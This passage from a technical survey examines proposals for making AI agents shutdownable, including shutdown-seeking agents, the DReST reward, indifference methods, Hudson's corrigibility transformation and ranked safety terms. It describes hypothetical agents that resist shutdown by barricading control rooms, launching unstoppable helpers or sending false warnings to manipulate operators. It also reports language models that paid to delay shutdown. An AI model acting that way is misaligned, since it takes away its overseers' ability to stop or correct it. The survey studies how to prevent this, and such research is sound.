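The second formula works better when the robot can influence the instruction. Suppose the robot receives 120 orders on half of all days and 60 on the other half, and can send its operators a false storm warning. If it sends one every slow day, the operators stop it on those days, and its average given H=1 rises from 90 to 120 while its total deliveries fall. The average under do(H=1) stays at 90 because it still includes the slow days. The first formula is also undefined for a policy under which nobody ever says "carry on".

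Carey and Everitt use the second formula in their causal indifference design, which maximises

E[U_N | do(H=1)] + E[U_S | do(H=0)].

They note that this design doesn't need both instructions to have a positive probability, because each term counts in full however unlikely its instruction is. With a penalty of k for failing to shut down, the half-stopper from the helper example scores 12 − k and the stoppable worker scores 10, so the stoppable worker scores higher when k exceeds 2. A constraint would favour the stoppable worker however much the helper earned.

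### Work as a means to shutdown

All three formulas assume that the agent's objective includes U_N. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose leaving it out. Their agent has one final goal, to be shut down, and does useful work only because its designers have prevented it from shutting down immediately. For example, they might put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and give the agent access once it has completed its tasks.

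The safe also works as a tripwire. If the agent learns to break codes, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so its designers find out about the new ability without suffering an attack. In other versions, the designers put the shutdown procedure on a website to detect whether the agent has got online, or place the button outside the agent's locked room to detect whether it has escaped.

Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and reward the agent in training each time it presses the button. They add that shutdown avoids a problem they call entrenchment. An agent that must make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to make more or count again, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do either.

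Such an agent has a shutdown incentive, although it would stop just as readily without an instruction. It lacks an optimisation incentive, because it pursues U_N only as far as its operators make shutdown depend on U_N. If they open the safe after 1,000 parcels, the agent has no reason to deliver another, or to handle any parcel more carefully than the inspection requires. The designers no longer have to write U_N into the objective, but they have to build an equally good test of the work into the barrier.

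The agent may also find a quicker way to get shut down, which is why Soares and colleagues barred agents from causing their own shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose the agent values shutdown after t hours at 0.99^t, and honest work leads to shutdown after ten hours. Honest work is then worth about 0.90. If the agent can alarm its operators into shutting it down after one hour, that is worth 0.99, so it will do that instead.

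Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe because the agent shuts down, and the designers learn what was wrong with the barrier and try again. They also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing but has not quite shut down. If that stage lasted 20 hours, alarming the operators would be worth only about 0.81, and honest work would be the better choice.

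This answer works for an agent that is only a nuisance. It is less convincing for one that can make serious threats, because operators who feel endangered will want the fastest shutdown available, and a capable agent can predict that. Goldstein and Robinson accept that suitable barriers may be impossible for a superintelligent agent, but they doubt this would be easy to show.

They call the lost usefulness a "safety tax" and suggest a way to avoid it. Developers could build shutdown-seeking agents first, use them to test the development process, and then switch to agents with ordinary goals for deployment. They acknowledge that the deployed agents would lack the tripwire. Those agents would also bring back the original shutdown problem.

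*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a shutdown-seeking agent might do serious harm to ensure that nobody could ever turn it on again. Goldstein and Robinson had considered an agent that disempowers people before it shuts down, and argued that trying to shut down directly would be more reliable because people might otherwise block the shutdown.

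Goldstein and Robinson's answer about subagents is weaker. They expect the agent to build safe ones, since it would try to avoid subagents that pursue their tasks in undesirable ways. But a subagent that keeps making paperclips after the agent has shut down doesn't interfere with the agent's only goal, so S=0 may never come about. They also accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. It would therefore accept shutdown but not correction in general, and they present their proposal as an approach to safety that doesn't require corrigibility.

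### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal keeps the ordinary objective but removes the agent's preferences about how long it runs. Call everything the agent does up to its shutdown a run. Thornley and colleagues want agents to meet a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, which has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length.
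2. It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

An agent here prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose a short run can collect one coin or two, and a long run can collect three or four. A POST agent always takes two coins over one and four over three, but it chooses at random between the short run with two coins and the long run with four.

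No utility function can describe this agent. It has no preference between the short run with two coins and either of the long runs, so a utility function would have to assign all three the same utility, but the agent prefers the long run with four coins to the one with three. Its preferences are incomplete, so the proposal avoids Thornley's theorems about the shutdown problem, which assume complete preferences. The optimisation incentive then has to apply separately to each length, with the agent choosing the run with the highest U_N among runs of that length.

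An agent that chooses between lengths at random might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent hardly ever chooses a length outright. It chooses between actions that each leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. They expect a competent POST agent to meet a further condition in these cases, that it never pays to make one length more likely than another. (They call this neutrality, but "no-payment condition" avoids confusion with a score of the same name below.)

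For example, suppose that if the delivery robot barricades the control room, it will deliver five fewer parcels, whether or not its operators stop it at noon. A robot that meets the no-payment condition therefore won't barricade the room, no matter how much doing so would reduce the chance of a noon shutdown.

Thornley and colleagues argue for expecting this by comparing the agent to a person who is happy to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. That person wastes money, and training would probably remove the same habit from a capable agent. The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown always has some downside, so that for any way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown does at least as well at every length and better at some length. If resisting has no downside, the condition gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Thornley and colleagues call the argument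 plausible but "somewhat speculative".

The condition doesn't secure shutdown ability either. In an online reply about *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later paper on the same proposal, a defender accepted that a POST agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at every length. The unstoppable helper meets this condition because it adds 2 units whether or not the main process stops. The defender also argued that an agent's copies would share its lack of preference, and that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't do so to hide its subagents. The first argument doesn't cover a helper that isn't a copy, and the second helps only if people notice the helper before it starts.

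### The DReST reward and its two scores

An ordinary reward trains an agent to settle on whichever length pays best. To make it choose at random, Thornley and colleagues devised the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series of "mini-episodes". It can't tell them apart or remember which lengths it chose before. In mini-episode number i, a coin of value c earns it a reward of

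λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run start out with equal rewards. The first factor falls as the agent repeats a length.

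With λ = 0.9, two lengths and two mini-episodes, an agent that always collects the most it can earns 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it earns 0.949 if it repeats the length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length therefore earns 1.949 in total, while one that chooses each length with probability 0.5 averages 2.001. Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't alternate on purpose because it doesn't know which mini-episode it is in. The incentive to vary the length grows over a longer series. After ten mini-episodes of one length, choosing it again earns 0.59 and switching earns 1.69.

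Two scores measure the result. If L is the length of the run and C is the value of the coins the agent collects, then

Neutrality = −Σ P(L=l) · log₂ P(L=l)

Usefulness = Σ P(L=l) · E[C | L=l] / max E[C | L=l]

Both sums run over the possible lengths, and the maximum is over all policies. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one mini-episode has the highest possible score on both measures.

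### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most the agent can collect is a coin worth 2 in the shorter run and a coin worth 3 in the longer one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 mini-episodes each.

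| Reward in training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and took the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. Their Usefulness was only 0.036 lower, but the difference in coin value is larger. If carried out without error, the ordinary policy would collect an average of 3 per run and the DReST policy 2.5, which is one sixth less.

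The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones, so Thornley and colleagues concluded that the "shutdownability tax", the extra training the method needs, was small. This measure doesn't include the coins an agent forgoes by choosing the shorter run.

Outside a gridworld, designers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of a given length, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving m out. In their test grid, one coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. That is not a very demanding score, since an agent can reach 0.5 while choosing the same length 89% of the time. They argue that it may be enough, because somebody who accepts the toss of a biased coin still has no reason to give anything up to bias it further.

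In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks instead of lookup tables, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the agents in grids they had not seen in training. The paper's October 2026 revision gives these results, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
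| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents scored 11% and 17% higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, which surprised the researchers. Because the ordinary agents had done better in the training grids, *Towards shutdownable agents* suggests that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting, or relying too much on details of those grids.

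The way Usefulness is calculated may explain part of the gain. It weights each length by how often the agent chooses it, so an agent can raise its score by more often choosing lengths at which it collects a larger share of the available coins. For example, an agent that collects 90% of the available coins in short runs and 60% in long ones scores 0.6 if it always chooses long runs and 0.75 if it chooses each length half the time, even though its skill is the same. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the weighting should have helped the DReST agents in the training grids too. Separate figures for each length would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

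### Experiments with language models

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that a language model trained with DReST reached maximum Usefulness and near-maximum Neutrality. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results. For the October revision, they used larger models, put the options in random order and had the models reason briefly before answering.

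Four models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b) were trained on 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model has to analyse a dataset for an economist. It can choose shutdown after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or choose shutdown after 100,000 timesteps and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing randomly between the analyses that score 5 and 9, which are the best available for each shutdown time.

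On 500 test prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task, the DReST models had Neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. These scores are slightly too low because they are estimated from eight answers per prompt, so even a model that tossed a fair coin would score only about 0.90. Usefulness was at least 0.99 for every DReST model. In the economist's case, though, a model that chose at random would score 7 on average, compared with 9 for one that always ran longer.

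These prompts test POST. A second set tests the no-payment condition, which the researchers had not trained for directly. In one prompt, a model must summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its summary scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case its summary scores 9. It can spend time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but this lowers both scores by 2. A model that maximises expected score would write the script, because it raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a model that meets the no-payment condition would not. In a follow-up set, the expected gain was smaller, with a median of 0.4 points.

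| Model | Paid to delay shutdown: ordinary reward | Paid to delay shutdown: DReST | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: DReST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made all four models less likely to give something up to delay shutdown, but on the main test each still did so in about two thirds of its answers or more. The models had largely learned to choose at random between lengths, but this carried over only partly to choices about probabilities. That fits poorly with the biased coin argument, which predicts that a competent agent will carry the habit over. Larger models may be more consistent, but these results don't test that.

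Three findings count against the explanation that DReST lowered the rates simply by making the models' answers more random in general. First, Qwen3-14B and Granite 4.2 8B fell below 50% in the follow-up set, which noise alone would not cause in models that started well above it. Second, the DReST models still changed the shutdown probabilities in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other. Third, raising the untrained Qwen3-14B's sampling temperature to 1.6, which made its answers more random, changed the rates by at most about two percentage points.

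None of these prompts includes an instruction to stop, so the results don't directly measure the shutdown incentive. They measure what models choose in a written scenario that states the scores and includes a request to consider what they "actually want" instead of only doing the arithmetic. The same models might choose differently when doing real work with tools.

### The coins that Usefulness doesn't count

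Thorstad objects that an agent can have maximum Usefulness and still perform badly. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. An agent with maximum Neutrality presses it half the time. Both agents have maximum Usefulness because each collects as many coins as it can in the run length it chose. If the short run leaves time for only one coin, the ordinary agent averages 2 coins and the neutral agent 1.5.

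The difference grows with the number of coins that only a long run can reach. With 100 coins in the long run and one in the short run, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5, though both score 1 on Usefulness. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit. The neutral agent loses less than half of the coins it could collect when there are two run lengths, but it can lose a larger share when there are more. If it chooses among ten lengths with equal probability and nearly all the coins require the longest, it collects about a tenth of what it could.

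Thorstad compares the neutral agent to somebody who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way they would be better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can at each run length but ignores its own influence on the length. Thorstad calls the resulting loss a high safety tax and argues that an agent should often prefer longer runs, because it can use the time to do more good.

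*Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that expected task score better matches the intuitive notion of usefulness than its own measure does. But in the example grid, an agent could achieve a high expected task score only by always choosing the longer run, and it would then have a preference between lengths. Thornley and colleagues had already written that they want agents to collect more coins, "but not if it means violating POST". Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the requirement to pursue goals competently.

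That is a fair description, but the compromise is there because rewarding total coins teaches an agent to prefer longer runs, and the same preference gave the delivery robot a reason to barricade the control room. Thorstad is right that a longer run is often better for everyone, but people can still provide one by leaving the agent on. Under the proposal, the agent no longer decides how long it runs, and little is lost when someone else is there to make that decision well.

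The loss should also be smaller in deployment than in the grids. A deployed agent rarely gets to choose how long it runs before shutdown, so the requirement to choose randomly between lengths matters less than the requirement not to sacrifice reward to influence when shutdown happens. That requirement still allows long-term investment, so the robot may give up one parcel this morning to deliver three more this afternoon. Similarly, a person who is sure that nothing they do will affect when they die still has reason to save for next year.

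Some of the loss would remain, though. Suppose that in the legal example the model could take a shortcut that raises its score by 1, to 4 with an early shutdown and 10 without one, but annoys the client enough to raise the chance of early shutdown from 65% to 95%. Its expected score falls from 5.1 to 4.3. The no-payment condition still requires the shortcut, because it scores higher whether or not the model is shut down early. This is the tax evader's reasoning in a realistic setting. Since the agent wouldn't sacrifice score to resist shutdown, the client could stop it and have it retrained to avoid such shortcuts. That is an adequate remedy for a bad summary, but not for a shortcut that does permanent damage.

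Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they are likely to do so is too weak to justify a large loss in performance. It also depends on the size of that loss, which nobody has measured outside simple settings. *Towards shutdownable agents* proposes, as future work, training agents to meet the no-payment condition and then measuring how much they achieve in unfamiliar environments, without adjusting for the length of the run.

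## Agent designs that aim to meet all three criteria

Thornley's proposal avoids the shutdown problem by giving the agent no preference about how long it runs. The designs below let the agent rank every outcome but change the objective V it uses to rank them. Each design can be tested on the helper example, in which a second process that nobody can stop raises the agent's earnings from 10 to 12.

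### Utility indifference

The simplest design gives the agent a fixed reward c for stopping when told to. For the delivery robot, c = 50 is too low, because barricading the control room scores 95 and working scores only 90. At c = 100, working scores 100, so the robot leaves the control room alone. At c = 150, the robot's best option would be to alarm its operators so that they stop it.

Even c = 100 works only while a full day is worth 100 parcels. If a large order raises the day's value to 200, working is worth 180 and barricading is worth 195. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that wins the lottery and so gains a reason to prevent its shutdown.

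Utility indifference, a technique that their co-author Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2010, replaces c with an amount that follows the agent's prospects. In the version they analyse, the objective is

V = U_N if H=1, and V = U_S + f(a1) if H=0,

where the compensating term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | H=1 ; a1] − E[U_S | H=0 ; a1].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had told it to stop. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, so that it doesn't gain from being told to stop either.

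At D2, f is the same for every second action, so an agent that has been told to stop simply maximises U_S. At D1, the expected value of the objective is

p(H=1 ; a1) · E[U_N | H=1 ; a1] + p(H=0 ; a1) · (E[U_S | H=0 ; a1] + f(a1)).

Substituting f cancels the U_S terms and turns the bracket into E[U_N | H=1 ; a1]. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the whole expression equals E[U_N | H=1 ; a1]. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if nobody will tell it to stop, as in the helper example.

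| First action | U_N if told to carry on | Best U_S if told to stop | Compensation f | V if told to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch the helper | 12 | −1 | 13 | 12 |
| Don't launch it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Launching the helper scores 12 against 10 under either instruction, so the agent launches it. A heavier penalty in U_S wouldn't help. If a runaway helper lowered U_S by 1,000, the compensation would rise to 1,012 and V would still be 12. The design produces the half-stopper, which meets the shutdown incentive and the strict reading of the optimisation incentive but not shutdown ability.

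Carey and Everitt prove that a version of this design shuts down on instruction, but their proof assumes that the problem above does not arise. The proof also shows that the agent obeys only on distribution, because the objective gives no weight to how the agent would respond to an instruction that never arrives in practice.

Conditioning on H=1 also gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped when things go badly, as with the delivery robot's false storm warnings. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and that builds a small arm to press the button on tails. They call this "managing the news" and think that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with subagents, because compensating the agent for damage to its own shutdown seemed central to the technique.

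### A small gain from avoiding the button

Carey tests a related form of compensation in the games with a sign error, where one system in ten misjudges the risky action. The system is now hard-coded to shut down on command, but it can take a route on which nobody can give the command. Carey varies the system's rewards for shutting down and for taking that route.

| Reward for shutting down | Result of taking the other route | What the faulty system does | Best expected value for the human |
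| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No special gain or loss | Takes the route | Negative |
| Large | No special gain or loss | Shuts down, but so does a sound system | 0 |
| Compensation | Small loss | Lets people shut it down | Positive |
| Compensation | Small gain | Takes the route | Negative |

Without a reward for shutting down, the faulty system avoids the button because people sometimes press it by mistake. A large reward solves that problem, but it makes every system shut down, including sound ones. A sound system could have taken the safe action, which is worth 1 to the human, but it scores higher on its own objective by shutting down.

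Compensation gives the system as much reward as it expected from continuing once it had reached the button. The system then has no reason to avoid the button for its own sake, so it keeps the button within reach if the other route brings even a slight loss, but not if that route brings a slight gain. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic, since an agent might find another use for the hardware or computing power that the button takes up. Holtman's factory agent had the same weakness, and would disable its button if doing so gained it a tenth of a petrol car.

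Designers could instead compensate the system for everything it would have earned by taking the other option. But if they keep the system exactly indifferent, its objective no longer determines what it does. They could break ties in favour of the human's orders, but the system would be indifferent in every situation where it could shut down, so it would follow orders about everything in those situations. Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

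### Bets on being shut down

A more general argument against indifference appears in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which considers two conditions that a designer might want:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions give the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U_N than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever it does to the probability of shutdown.

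Weak indifference is close to Thornley's no-payment condition. Sane pure bets expresses the idea that the agent should otherwise pursue U_N well.

The proof uses a single decision with four options. The original story is about a courier who carries bets between two countries at war, and a reader suggested the shutdown version. The agent either alarms or reassures its overseers, and either starts a long project, which is worthwhile if the agent keeps running, or prepares to stop, which is worthwhile if it is shut down. Two of the four combinations take extra effort and lower U_N by 0.1.

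| Option | U_N if it carries on | U_N if stopped | Probability of carrying on | Expected U_N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Alarm people, start the project | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2. Alarm people, prepare to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3. Reassure people, prepare to stop | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4. Reassure people, start the project | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Options 1 and 2 give the same probability of shutdown, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer 2 to 1. For the same reason, it must prefer 4 to 3. Option 3 beats option 2 in both columns, and option 1 beats option 4 in both, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer 3 to 2 and 1 to 4. It must therefore prefer 2 to 1, 1 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 2, which is a cycle. A similar example exists for any U_N that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both conditions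 everywhere.

The circle depends on the agent being able to influence whether the instruction is given. If every option gave the same probability of shutdown, an option that was better in both columns would also be better on average, and the two conditions would agree. But an agent built for indifference makes bad bets even when it has no such influence. Suppose that U_N counts the paperclips in a year's time. The utility-indifferent agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so however likely a press was, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

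This agent still meets the optimisation incentive, which covers only what happens when people tell it to carry on. Sane pure bets requires more, and the example gives a reason for this, since people who stop the agent are left with the losses from its bet that they wouldn't. Counting the lost paperclips in U_S does not fix the problem under utility indifference, because f compensates the agent for the loss.

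Sane pure bets may not be the right condition either. The same reader imagined an AI system whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes people love the system and never want to stop it. If the probability of shutdown is about zero either way, the virus ranks higher under sane pure bets, because the condition compares probabilities of shutdown without accounting for how the agent brought them about. The reader suggested evaluating U_N and U_S separately, each under an instruction that is set from outside.

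### Causal indifference

That suggestion is close to causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt attribute to Taylor (2016). Its objective, as before, is

E[U_N | do(H=1)] + E[U_S | do(H=0)].

The agent's response to "stop" affects only the second term, so when told to stop it does whatever scores best on U_S. Its response to "carry on" affects only the first term. Its first action affects both terms, but not by changing the instruction, because the intervention sets H regardless of what the agent did. So the agent has no reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown order, but it still has to be ready for one.

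Suppose this agent receives a penalty of k for failing to stop. If the two terms have equal weight, it forgoes the unstoppable helper once k exceeds 2. But the instruction to stop arrives only one time in five. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, launching the helper scores 0.8 × 12 − 0.2k and not launching it scores 0.8 × 10, so the agent forgoes the helper only if k exceeds 8.

The human was also indifferent between the half-stopper and the stoppable worker when the harm was eight. So if the weights match the real probabilities and k equals the harm a runaway helper does, the agent makes the best choice for the human. Equal weights make the agent more careful than matching weights do, and the difference grows as shutdown becomes rarer. If people stop the agent one time in a hundred, k must exceed 198 with matching weights, while 2 is still enough with equal weights. Equal weights suit a designer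 who thinks the agent will underestimate how often people need to stop it.

A helper that usually obeys is harder to rule out. Suppose it ignores the stop signal 1% of the time. With equal weights, launching it scores 12 − 0.01k, so the agent forgoes it only if k exceeds 200. Carey and Everitt's proof uses a cruder bound, under which k must exceed twice the largest expected U_N, divided by the probability that the policy fails to shut down. Here that means a k above 2,400. The designer therefore needs to know how much the agent could gain and how small a probability of failure is worth preventing. An error that inflates U_N a thousandfold raises the required k by the same factor.

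When k is large enough, causal indifference achieves more than utility indifference. The agent finds an obedient policy if one exists, and it is obedient under do(H=0), so it shuts down whether the user is contented or annoyed. Because the agent is not compensated for losses in U_S, a designer can make it refuse the paperclip bet by including the lost paperclips in U_S.

The weakness of this design is that the agent plans for situations that almost never arise. In reality, people press the button because they want the agent to stop. Under do(H=1), the agent also has to consider cases where people want it to stop but their instruction never registers. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a case where people might turn to bombs if the button fails to depress. They could be told not to, but the post calls that fix brittle and unrealistic. It attributes the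 problem to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability, which gives the agent strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. The delivery example was a mild case, since the robot chose the closed van so that it could work through storms in which its operators would have stopped it.

### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, also uses what the agent would earn if nobody stopped it, but makes this depend on the agent's own choice to refuse to be stopped. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the possibility of updates, including shutdown, never affects which actions are best. More exactly, the optimal actions in every situation must stay the same if we suppose that, in any chosen set of situations, a proper update signal would leave the goal unchanged. A signal is "proper" if it arrives through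 a channel the developers have approved.

The construction starts from an ordinary goal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the agent expects under that goal if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. The transformation then has four steps:

1. Pay the agent Q(s, a) as an immediate reward and have it ignore all later rewards. It makes the same choices as before, including any that protect its goal.
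2. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update and one that accepts. Barricading the control room becomes a waste of parcels, because refusing achieves the same thing for free.
3. Pay both versions of an action as if the agent had refused. It then has nothing to gain from refusing.
4. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.

The resulting reward is Q(s, a with refusal), plus δ if the agent accepts. For the delivery robot with δ = 1, the values are as follows.

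| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work, refuse to stop at noon | 100 | 100 |
| Work, accept | 90 | 101 |
| Barricade the control room, refuse | 95 | 95 |
| Barricade the control room, accept | 95 | 96 |

The robot now works normally and stops if told to. Hudson proves that, until the first proper signal arrives, an agent with the transformed goal earns the same expected reward as one with the original goal. The main condition is that the agent's goal doesn't directly affect anything in the world except the chance of an update. Performance may improve, because the agent no longer spends resources on resisting. The robot delivers 100 parcels on a day when nobody stops it, up from 95 when its best option was to barricade the control room.

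The bonus doesn't need to outweigh errors in the goal. If a bug adds a million to the value of a plan, it does so whether or not the agent accepts the instruction, so accepting still scores δ more. A fixed penalty lacks this property when the agent doubts the instruction. Hudson also addresses the worry that an agent might persuade itself to expect a large reward. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the reward depends on the beliefs it held when it chose.

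None of this protects shutdown ability. In the helper example, an agent that refused every order would earn 12 with the helper and 10 without it, so the transformed agent launches the helper and then willingly stops its own process, as the half-stopper does.

Hudson therefore extends the method to subagents and successors. The agent receives a penalty for any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal, and the penalty is larger than the most it could gain from that action. The agent can also veto updates to anything it creates, without penalty. It values its plans as if it used this veto, so it rates a stoppable helper as highly as an unstoppable one, apart from a small deduction for building in the switch. With a penalty of 3, the unstoppable helper scores 12 − 3 = 9, working alone scores 10, and the helper with a switch scores 11.5, so the agent builds the helper with a switch.

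For the extended version, the claim that performance is preserved is narrower. Hudson compares the agent with one that already incurs the penalty, and that agent also gets 11.5 instead of 12. This meets the floor, and no stoppable policy in the example could do better. The main difficulty is that someone has to list every action that creates an incorrigible agent. Hudson points out that when those actions are very useful, an agent will try almost as hard to find one that technically isn't on the list. The method also doesn't discourage ways of blocking an update signal that lose the agent no utility, so developers have to make sure that interfering with the signal causes a large loss.

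#### Two experiments

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile shut it down with probability 0.9. One tile sent a proper signal, which most of the agents could refuse without penalty, and the other sent an improper one. The agent could also push a button to disable either tile. The results below are for the case where the improper tile was already off, with 64 training runs per design.

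| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the proper tile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Small reward for accepting | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| Unable to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

Since the tile sent its signal only 90% of the time, 92% is about as high as the acceptance rate could go. The transformed agents also reached the goal in every run with both tiles off.

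The figure for the large reward suggests that the other agents had not finished learning. Agents given that reward earned 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, so an optimal agent would have accepted. Hudson first trained every agent to refuse shutdown, then gave it 1,024 further episodes. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn the transformed goal quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what the rival rewards would produce with enough training.

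In the second experiment, agents earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If they picked an unripe fruit that was under supervision, they usually received an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of test environments, while the ordinary agents refused in 95%. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so in 96%, but they often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one.

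The agents that couldn't refuse are the most informative comparison because they have the hard-coded rule that Carey recommended. In the fruit experiment, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per environment, against 7.8 for the ordinary agents, and so avoided most updates. In the first experiment, they disabled the tile. Both results support the warning that an agent with such a rule has a reason to avoid situations where the rule applies.

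Hudson's remedy carries its own risk, however, because developers have to give the agent a working veto and rely on training to ensure that it never uses it. If training fails, the agent can ignore its operators without penalty, which is the opposite of what Carey wanted from a shutdown button. A developer could perhaps remove the veto after training, but the agent's values would then depend on a power it no longer has.

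Hudson also notes that a corrigible agent may do permanent damage before anyone updates it, and that people may not know what to change its goal to. Both experiments are small, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on large language models.

### Ranked safety terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, describes an agent that puts several safety goals above its task. It uses the partially observable off-switch game, but also lets the assistant send messages to the human. The assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Five terms determine the assistant's score.

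| Rank | Term | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact |
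| 5 | Task | The ordinary utility, between −B and B |

In the workshop version, published in February 2026, the second and fourth terms measure changes against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. The low-impact measures can include whether the assistant's own values have changed, which gives the assistant a reason not to rewrite them.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the terms, with weights α1 to α5 in descending order. The weights must also satisfy

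α1 > α3 + α4/2 + Bα5,

α3 > α4/2 + Bα5,

α4 > 2Bα5/c,

where c is in effect the size of the smallest penalty that the low-impact term can impose. The third condition makes even that smallest penalty outweigh the whole range of the task utility. As in Aslund and Carey's bounded sum, this works only because the task utility has a limit.

Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off switch unchanged, tells the truth and has no measurable side effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The result holds however information is divided between the human and the assistant, so it covers the file-deletion example. There, an assistant maximising the human's utility would run its legacy code without asking. Nayebi's ranked assistant asks first, and so gives up the extra value of acting alone.

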